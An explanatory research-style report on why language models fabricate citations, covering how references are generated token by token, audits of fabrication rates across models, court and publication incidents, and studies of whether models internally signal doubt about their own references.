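# Fabricated citations and internal uncertainty signals in language models

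## What is a fabricated citation, and what could count as doubt inside a model?

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce fabricated citations when people ask for sources, and the references usually look correct. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, gives an example from marketing research. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was asked for recent papers on RFM analysis (a way of sorting customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy). It offered a 2010 article, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, and placed it on pages 1 to 10 of volume 12, issue 1 of the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*.

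The article does not exist, but several parts of the citation are real, including the journal. Ravindra Chitturi and Rajagopal Raghunathan wrote a paper together on product preferences, though the model got both of their initials wrong. A 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee has a title beginning "RFM and CLV". Niimi concludes that the model merged several real records into one fabricated citation.

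Researchers use *hallucination* for any false content that a model presents as fact, and a fabricated citation is one kind. Some prefer *confabulation*, which means filling a gap in knowledge with something plausible but invented.

### How a model writes a reference

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may receive as D, EEP, SEE and K. The model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

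The model therefore generates a reference piece by piece. After "Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing", it presumably assigns nearly all the probability to "Practice". After "pages 1 to", dozens of numbers may be about equally likely, but sampling still picks one. *GhostCite* (2026) points out that references follow rigid templates, which makes their form easy to imitate.

The probabilities come from training. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve the predictions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, stresses that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. Spelling follows regular patterns, so large models rarely get it wrong. A pet's birthday follows no pattern,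 so a model that did not learn the date from its training text can only guess. The volume and page numbers in a citation are similarly hard to predict from patterns.

Unless it is connected to a search tool, a trained model relies on its parameters, which store frequently repeated facts strongly and rare ones weakly or not at all. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined 100 computer-science references generated by GPT-4.1, using each paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often its details appear in training text. Accuracy began to rise at around 90 citations, and above roughly 1,200 the model reproduced records almost word for word. It got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than venues and page numbers. The sample is small and covers a single model, but the results suggest that a model can remember only part of a reference.

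Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and sometimes decline. The result is a *post-trained model*, the kind that ChatGPT and Claude run on.

As a language model turns incoming text into output probabilities, each of its layers computes numbers called *activations*, or hidden states. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) derives a value for each of 27,648 neurons in each of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available model from Alibaba. That is about 1.77 million values per token. Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers. Models learn their own strategies during training, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that developers do not understand most of these strategies.

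Parts of the process are still fairly clear. For the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe three steps in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, based on earlier work by Geva and colleagues. Early layers build a representation of Obama that is rich in associated facts, middle layers carry that information to the end of the prompt, and upper layers extract the city.

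### Kinds of wrong citation

A *metadata error* is a wrong year, venue or similar detail in a reference that still identifies a real work. For example, one record that Niimi collected is for "Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention", a real paper. The model named the first author correctly but made up co-authors and page numbers. "Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data", which the model assigned to an engineering journal, is a fabricated citation because it matches no known paper. A real title attached to another work's authors is also a fabricated citation, because no single work fits the description.

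Researchers' counts depend on where they draw this boundary. Ansari (2026) classified by hand 100 fabricated citations from papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 66 were total fabrications and 27 had only some corrupted details. Under a stricter definition, some of those 27 might count as metadata errors.

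A citation can also be wrong when the reference is accurate, because the work does not support the sentence that cites it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sort such cases into nine categories. In one example, a source describes difficulties in analysing sentiment on Twitter, and the citing sentence extends the finding to all social media. Human authors often make such errors. A 2015 review of medical papers, which Liu and colleagues cite, estimated a quotation error rate of 25.4%. Catching these errors requires reading the source. They also provide little evidence about whether a model registers that a work does not exist, because the cited work does exist.

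Existence is much easier to check, which is why references suit research on hallucination. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, proposed them as a "model organism" for the field, like the fruit fly in biology. Titles are specific and rarely change, and publishers want people to find them, so a web search for the exact title is a good, simple test, which loosely worded factual claims lack. When four computer scientists checked 100 titles by hand, each agreed with the search engine on at least 99.

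Researchers can also check each field of a reference separately. Chen and colleagues checked the title, authors, venue, year and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) against OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works. This gives five verdicts per reference, so researchers can compare the verdict on the authors with the model's activations at the authors' names. Because catalogues have gaps and may list the published version of a paper when the model cited the preprint, a second model with web access rechecked the doubtful cases. Two human experts agreed with 93% of a sample of 200 final labels, which is good but leaves some noise in any detector's measured score.

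### Where doubt could show

The simplest way to look for doubt in a model is to ask how confident it is in each answer, then compare the stated figures, such as "90% confident", with how often it is right. In tests reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Part of the difficulty is that a stated confidence is generated text, which training shapes like any other phrase. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found that two models' figures clustered at a few values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 before special training.

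Doubt could also show as variation between answers to the same question, since a model chooses tokens partly by chance. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A model with a firm memory of the date should give the same one nearly every time. Steyvers and colleagues measure this consistency as the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. This measure can miss errors because a model can also repeat the same false answer.

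A third place to look for doubt is the model's activations. Researchers can record them for many references whose status they already know, then train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the activations which references are fabricated, without needing the model to report anything. But the probe will use any signal that improves its predictions, including the obscurity of the topic. Its success also shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it when writing.

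Finally, many models write out a *chain of thought*, reasoning text that comes before the answer. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" by spelling the word out and checking each letter. A model could likewise write that it cannot recall who wrote a paper. This would be the easiest evidence of doubt to read, but its absence would be only weak evidence that the model had no doubt, because models don't necessarily write down everything that influences their answers.

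### Calibration and AUROC

Research on this topic often uses two measures, which can give conflicting results. One is *calibration*, how closely confidence matches accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. *CALIBER* (2026) gives the general form as Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p, which means that among answers with confidence p, a fraction p should be correct.

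*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of a detector's scores. For a detector of fabricated references, it is the probability that a randomly chosen fabricated reference gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose two models state how confident they are that each of the same five references is real:

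| Reference | Does the work exist? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 60% |
| 2 | Yes | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | No | 85% | 60% |
| 4 | Yes | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | No | 70% | 60% |

Three of the five works (60%) exist, but Model A's average confidence is 84%, so it is overconfident. Its confidence scores still help to separate real references from fabricated ones. Pairing each fabricated reference with each real one gives six pairs, and the fabricated reference has the lower confidence in five of them. The exception is the pair of references 3 and 4. If low confidence is used as the sign of fabrication, the AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Model B gives all five references 60% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish real references from fabricated ones. Every pair is a tie, and ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.5.

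Model A's pattern occurs in practice. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry. On the 87 problems in the main analysis, its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it solved only nine problems, or 10.3%. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, which means that about 71% of the time, a problem it solved had received a higher estimate than one it failed to solve. That figure is rough because there were only nine successes, but the ranking would have helped anyone choosing which problems to try first.

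Post-training can make a model less calibrated. Charts reprinted by Kalai and colleagues show that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions as a base model, but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards preferred answers. Even a well-calibrated model can fabricate. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts with no pattern behind them, a calibrated base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It spreads its probability over many possible dates, then outputs one sampled from them.

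### False, or without basis

A signal with a high AUROC might indicate that a reference is false, or only that the model has no basis for it. Either kind of signal would separate many invented references from real ones, so a high AUROC does not establish which kind it is. The difference matters a good deal for whether the model "knows" that it is fabricating.

Agrawal and colleagues distinguish correctness from *groundedness*, meaning support in the training data. The claim that people use only 10% of their brains is false, but a model that repeats it may have seen it many times. A guess has no such support but can still be right by luck. Cheang and colleagues show how correctness and groundedness can diverge inside a model. A model that completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" may have nothing stored about her. If it gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago, it is drawing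 on a strong, real association between him and the city, but the answer is wrong. In the two fairly small models they examined, activations mainly reflected whether the model was recalling something, so the activations for errors like the Chicago one looked much like those for correct answers.

The RFM reference may contain both conditions, since "RFM and CLV" comes from a real source but the page range seems to have none. A signal of ignorance could therefore appear at the page numbers and be missing at the start of the title.

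A guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, but an invented combination of authors, title, journal and pages has almost no chance of matching a real work. A model that registered that it had no basis for a reference would therefore need only one more inference to conclude that the reference is false. Whether it makes that inference matters for Google DeepMind's distinction between misalignment and mistakes, because a student who guesses in an exam is doing something different from one who writes down an answer knowing it is wrong.

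Do language models have internal signals that distinguish the references they invent from those they remember, and can they use those signals when they answer? If so, is a fabricated citation still a mistake the model makes unknowingly?

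## How often do models invent references, and which parts do they get wrong?

In an early study, Walters and Wilder had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked the 636 references by hand. Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports, as the field's starting point, that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Both models are long out of date. Several much larger audits in 2026 found a wider range of rates, partly because models differ and partly because researchers count differently.

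### Errors by field

Chen and colleagues provide the most detailed data on which parts of a reference models get wrong. They asked nine open models for 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer-science topics, in eight citation styles and without access to search. This produced about 108,000 references. The table shows the percentage of correct entries for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the most accurate of the nine, and the averages across all nine models, calculated from the published results.

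| Field | Qwen2.5-32B, 5 references | Qwen2.5-32B, 15 references | Nine models, 5 references | Nine models, 15 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 16.0 | 13.1 | 14.8 | 9.0 |
| Venue | 39.8 | 38.6 | 31.5 | 24.4 |
| Title | 45.8 | 40.2 | 44.7 | 30.1 |
| Year | 43.0 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 31.2 |
| DOI | 54.9 | 53.5 | 30.1 | 23.6 |
| Whole reference | 10.5 | 8.0 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

Every model made the most errors in the author field, at every list length. Venues were usually the next worst, while titles and years were more accurate and close to each other. One likely reason authors were worst is that an author list contains several names, so there is more to get wrong than in a year. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 got first authors right even for fairly obscure papers, which suggests that many of the errors are in the co-authors' names.

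Oddly, Qwen2.5-32B got the DOI right more often than the title, even though a DOI is an arbitrary string. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model memorised an unusually large number of identifiers. Their checking method may also contribute, because it starts by looking up the DOI. If a model attaches one paper's DOI to another paper's title, the DOI could count as correct and the title as wrong.

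References were less accurate when models were asked for longer lists. The first two references in a list were the most accurate, and the rest were much worse. Chen and colleagues think models list the works they remember best first. If so, they fill the rest of a long list with works they remember less well or invent.

Citation style made no statistically significant difference to error rates. For every field, the rates in any two styles were less than four percentage points apart. This fits the idea that models learn the format of a reference more easily than its content.

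Training on reasoning seems to have made the models' references less accurate. Three of the nine models were "distilled", meaning their developers trained them to imitate a stronger model, here the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When asked for 15 references, the distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B got 3.0% entirely right, against 8.0% for the ordinary version. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.4% and 2.9%.

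### Commercial models

All nine of those models are fairly small. Naser tested ten commercially deployed models from six developers, again without search, by asking them for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models produced 69,557 citations, and software checked them against three scholarly databases. By Naser's main measure, the share of hallucinated citations ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

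That measure is strict. Each citation received a score from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the closest database record, and anything below 80 counted as hallucinated. But a second model with web access looked up 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real. Lowering the threshold to 65 narrows the range to between 9.3% for GPT-5-mini and 23.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and reduces the overall rate from about 42% to about 17%. The lower figures are probably closer to the share of cited works that don't exist.

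Newer models were not always better. Under the strict measure, OpenAI's small model improved from 45.3% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.4% (GPT-5-mini), but Anthropic's got worse, from 48.8% (Haiku 3.5) to 56.8% (Haiku 4.5). Given the same prompts, the two GPT-5 models also gave far fewer citations (about 3,300 and 3,600) than the other models, which each gave at least 6,800. Some of their advantage may therefore come from listing only well-known works, in line with the short lists in Chen and colleagues' data.

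Rates also varied by subject, from 26.6% in AI to 50.1% in structural engineering, where much of the literature is behind paywalls and presumably appears less often in training text. Every model did worse when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" references than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones.

Naser also included a control that earlier studies lacked, asking the models the same topical questions without requesting sources. None of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation, and Naser concludes that prompts induce the fabrication. That seems right for formal references, though the search software was deliberately conservative and could have missed a loose mention such as "a 2019 study". The control also doesn't show whether the same answers contained other invented facts.

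In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) tested whether the details of a request affect how often models fabricate citations. They gave four models 144 questions from six broad fields and asked for a paragraph with references, under five sets of instructions. Software labelled each of the 17,443 citations as existing, fabricated or unresolved. The highest share of existing citations in any condition was 47.5%, for Claude Sonnet when it wrote a survey of related work.

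Requiring publication dates within a given range reduced the share of references that exist more than any other single instruction. Claude Sonnet's share fell from 38.1% to 11.9%, and GPT-4o's from 23.5% to 1.9%. All the ranges ended in 2025, so many suitable papers may have been missing from the training data. Still, at most 2.6% of any model's references fell outside the required range. With all the constraints combined, GPT-4o still supplied more than seven references per answer, and about one in 200 was confirmed to exist. The models met the requirements for format, dates and, roughly, number of references, which they could do without knowing any papers.

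### Court filings and published papers

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where AI produced false material, typically fake citations. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. The true number of filings with fake citations must be higher, since the database covers only those that led to a court decision.

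Fabricated references in research papers became more common up to early 2026. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in four large collections and estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations entered them in 2025. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a study in *The Lancet* found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 277 biomedical papers in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, reported 100 hallucinated citations in 51 of the 4,841 papers it scanned from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated citations at three language-technology conferences over 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent event. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed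 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

### Why the rates are not comparable

Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that between 0.21% and 1.91% of citations in August 2025 were hallucinated, depending on the collection. These rates are far below those in any of the prompted tests, but the two aren't directly comparable. A prompted test counts every reference the model writes, whereas most references in a published paper come from the authors' own reading, and authors, moderators and reviewers remove some of the invented ones.

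Prompted tests also differ among themselves, because each has its own rule for deciding what is real. *Testing Our Foundations* describes a reference with a real title and the correct venue, but with authors who had nothing to do with the paper. Suppose the year is right as well. It is still a fabricated citation, but the audits would treat it in four ways:

- Naser gives 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The reference scores 80, which is just enough to count as real.
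- Zhao, Tang and Qian weight the title at 0.60, authors at 0.20, year at 0.15 and venue at 0.05. The reference scores 0.80, below their threshold of 0.85, so it is "unresolved".
- Chen and colleagues would mark the authors wrong and the other three fields right.
- Zhao, Wang and colleagues match titles only, so they would not count it at all.

Since authors are the field that models most often get wrong, this is unlikely to be a rare case.

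The "unresolved" category creates a similar problem. Zhao, Tang and Qian's software put between 36% and 61% of citations in this category, depending on the model and instructions. When they checked 35 of them by hand, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear. A study that counted every unresolved citation as fabricated would report a much higher rate than one that ignored them, even from identical output. The choice of subject, date range and list length also affects the rates. Comparisons between models within one audit are therefore more informative than comparisons between audits.

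### What search fixes

Many assistants can now look sources up, so they should not need to recall them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* checked the web addresses cited by ten search-connected systems, including two "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports. It counted an address as hallucinated if the page did not load and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of the web, had no copy. By this test, 3.0% to 13.3% of addresses were hallucinated. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may once have existed.

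Google's deep research agent had the worst result, at 13.3%, while OpenAI's had nearly the best, at 3.5%. So more searching does not by itself prevent fabrication. The difference may lie in how closely a system ties the URLs it writes to the pages it has visited.

When newer models had a simple tool to check whether each web address worked and could revise their answers, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5-nano had the same tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction.

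A working link doesn't guarantee a correct reference. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 real papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and asked for full bibliography entries. With ordinary web search, 28.2% of the entries were perfect. Another 6.7% contained false details, some of which seem to come from the model's own predictions rather than the source. For example, it changed the author "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad", and it sometimes made up page numbers it could not find.

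Access to DBLP, a computer-science bibliography, eliminated the false details. The model still left out information when it wrote the entries itself, and only 47.1% were perfect. When software copied the records directly from the database instead, 82.7% were perfect, and nearly all the remaining errors were real papers other than the ones Szeider meant. Retrieval can therefore largely solve the problem of non-existent works, but a model that writes the reference itself can still fill gaps from memory or learned patterns.

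### How often current models guess

The models in these audits are older than today's leading models. For current models, the best broad evidence comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in areas such as law, health and software engineering. It measures whether models guess when they don't know something, though it doesn't specifically test citations.

The test's "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

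hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10 would have a hallucination rate of 50%, although only 10% of its responses are false. Another model might answer 50 correctly, get 2 wrong and decline 48. Its rate would be only 4%, despite fewer correct answers, because it declines much more often.

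Current leading models differ by about this much. Artificial Analysis's November 2026 article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm's results page also lists 4% for Carbon at medium effort, so the rate may depend on settings as well as training.

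Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, with 79% of answers correct, and the highest net score, at 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, about 12% of its answers were wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. So even the most accurate model on this test seems to answer more often than it abstains when it lacks the correct answer.

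A low rate doesn't prove self-knowledge either, because a model could achieve one by declining almost every question. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has a rate of 8%. The measure also can't separate a blind guess from a falsehood that the model learned in training. A low rate combined with high accuracy would be stronger evidence, since a model can only achieve both if something distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't.

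### Agreement as a warning sign

Naser's audit suggests there may be such a difference for references. Of the titles that only one of the ten models produced, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those that two models gave in response to the same prompt and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. Repetition within one model was almost as good a sign that a reference was real. Each model received each request three times, and 88.9% of the references it gave at least twice were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave once.

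Naser attributes this to the training data, which contains real references but not invented ones. Agreement between models is therefore an easy filter to apply, but it favours famous works. Obscure real papers are likely to be among the 16.5%, and the filter would discard them. Models from the same developer also agree more with each other, probably because their training overlaps, so agreement among three related models is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated ones.

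The text of fabricated references also differs slightly from that of real ones. Naser found "et al." in only 5% of hallucinated citations, against 22% of real ones. A classifier Naser trained on the citation text alone, using features such as the number of authors and the length of the journal name, reached an AUROC of 0.876. It averaged 0.834 on models whose output it had not seen in training. A probe could score well by picking up these surface differences without detecting any uncertainty in the model.

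## Can a model recognise its own invented references when questioned?

A simple way to test for doubt is to show a model one of its own references in a new conversation and ask about it. Agrawal and colleagues (preprint 2023, conference proceedings March 2024) ran this test on six models: OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They picked 200 computer-science topics at random and asked each model for the titles of five existing works on each topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They labelled a title hallucinated if a Bing search for its exact wording found nothing. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6%, and the other four models between 66% and 77%.

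### Direct and indirect questions

The *direct query* asks whether the work exists. The model answers ten times, and the score is the share of answers that contain "yes". The *indirect query* asks who wrote the work, in three separate sessions, so that no answer can influence another. The same model then rates the overlap between each pair of author lists from 0 to 100%, and the score is the average. The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and avoid questions that invite a simple yes.

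One example is the invented title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". The model answered the direct query by saying that the paper exists. It answered the indirect query with different authors in different sessions: Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai; Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein; and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff. No name appears in more than one list, so every pair of lists has an overlap of 0. GPT-4's answers about *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, a real textbook, agreed completely and scored 1.

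Asking a model who wrote a paper can expose an invented reference that asking whether the paper exists would miss, because the question about authorship has far more possible answers. A plausible title biases the model towards saying the paper exists, and asking ten times may only repeat that bias. But a model with no stored authors for the paper has to pick names from thousands of candidates, and it is unlikely to pick the same ones three times. Naser's finding that repeated references are usually real relies on the same principle, as does semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning.

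The method can fail in both directions, as these four titles from GPT-4 show:

| Title | Does the work exist? | Agreement on authors |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning | Yes | 1 |
| High-Level Synthesis for Real-time Digital Signal Processing | Yes | 0 |
| Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing | No | 0 |
| Enterprise Modeling: Tackling Business Challenges with the 4EM Approach | No | 1 |

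The last title closely resembles a real book, *Enterprise Modeling with 4EM*, which may explain the consistent answers. Similarly, for the invented "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making", GPT-4 named Hillier and Lieberman in all three sessions. They wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Such cases seem fairly rare. In a random sample of 30 of GPT-4's invented titles, 26 scored 0.

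The indirect query and the simplest direct query performed about equally well across all of GPT-4's titles, with AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.887 respectively. The indirect query worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2. Neither method worked well for GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models. Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best results for every model, which suggests that the two methods catch partly different errors.

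### Missing information or disbelief?

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that, in this sense, a model "can be said to 'know'" when it is hallucinating references. This is a weak sense of "know", because inconsistent author lists show that the model has no firm memory of who wrote the work, not that it has recognised the work as fake. The lists could also be inconsistent because the model had learned a real work's title but not its authors. In a random sample of 30 of ChatGPT's real titles, eight scored 0, including the *Handbook of Imaging Materials*.

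The disagreement also shows up only when somebody compares the sessions, because the model gives a single list of authors in each one. The indirect query is therefore good evidence about what a model has stored, but it doesn't show that the model detected a problem while writing the reference.

The direct query comes closer to testing a belief, since "no" is a statement about whether the work exists. But a model might also answer "no" to any unfamiliar title.

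The paper's other main conclusion is stronger. Since a model can often detect its own invented references without outside help, the problem must lie partly in how it generates text and not only in what it learned. The GPT-4 results support this, because questioning the model revealed information that separates most of its real titles from its invented ones. The model made too little use of that information when generating text normally.

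### P(True) and P(IK)

The direct query builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Those models are now obsolete, and nearly all were base models, but the study introduced two measures that researchers still use.

*P(True)* is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. After the model answers a question, researchers show it the answer, ask whether it is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and measure the probability of "(A)" as the next token. If they cannot see the model's probabilities, they can estimate a similar quantity by counting "yes" answers, as in the direct query.

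When the prompt included 20 worked examples, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than the average answer. Without examples, calibration was poor and typical scores were close to 50%. Showing the model five of its own answers to the question before it judged one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as code.

Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary it draws between valid and invalid answers, or that it may be overconfident about them. Either would make invented references hard for the model to catch, since it wrote them because they were likely continuations.

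*P(IK)*, short for "probability that I know", is a model's prediction, made before it answers a question, of whether its answer will be correct. The models could not do this without training. For each of many trivia questions, the researchers sampled 30 answers and calculated the share that were right. They added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict that share.

On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The table shows results from a harder test, which was whether P(IK) generalised to other kinds of task. It gives the AUROC for the largest model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together.

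| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Guessing a passage's last word | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| School maths problems (never in training) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The ranking of questions carried over to other tasks to some extent, but calibration often did not. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was mostly too low on other tasks, and on the last-word task it was low for almost every question. Training on four tasks fixed that, but P(IK) was then too high on the school maths problems.

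P(IK) did rise when the prompt included relevant information. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question.

P(IK) might still measure only how hard a question is for models in general. To test this, the researchers compared two models of the same size trained on different text. Model A's average P(IK) was 46.3% on questions that only A got right and 40.8% on questions that only model B got right. B showed a similar difference in the other direction. So some of the signal was specific to each model, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

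### Asking current models about references

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested a version of the direct query on newer models. It asked each model to classify 1,119 bibliography entries as real or faulty without searching. The faulty entries included fabricated citations and entries with metadata errors, such as the wrong venue. The last column averages a model's accuracy on real entries and its accuracy on faulty ones, so guessing would give 50%.

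| Model | Faulty entries caught | Real entries wrongly flagged | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 77% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 60% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 caught as many faulty entries as the two Claude models, but largely because it flagged most entries, whether faulty or not. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely flagged anything. In a smaller test, rephrasing the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points but barely changed the order of the models. For almost every model, the hardest errors to catch were titles that differed from a real one by a word or two and author lists swapped between papers, both of which require exact recall to detect.

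The results for recent papers suggest that models often call a paper fake because they don't recognise it. When Kim and colleagues used real papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9%, and seven other models also did far worse. Reminding the models of their training cutoff in the prompt reduced these false alarms, mostly because the models then abstained. The two Claude models' rates stayed low, at 12.0% and 7.3%. These two models may be better at telling an unfamiliar paper from a fake one, or they may have seen these papers in training.

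Most of the faulty entries were real references that the researchers had deliberately altered, or inventions they had asked a model, usually GPT-5.1, to write, rather than mistakes the tested model had made while trying to cite real works. If models still have more trouble judging their own output, as they did in 2022, these figures probably overstate how well models would recognise their own fabricated citations.

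The usefulness of such a check also depends on how many references are faulty. At Opus 4.7's rates, if half the references in a list were faulty, about 85% of its flags would be correct. If only 2% were faulty, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference papers, about 11% of its flags would be correct.

### Stated confidence

Asking for a percentage should give more information than asking for a yes or no. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. They evaluated the results with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and random guessing among four options with 25% confidence gives 0.1875.

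Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guessing baseline, and the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367.

Accuracy alone doesn't explain the best Brier scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been about 0.143. Its actual score was better than that, so its stated confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

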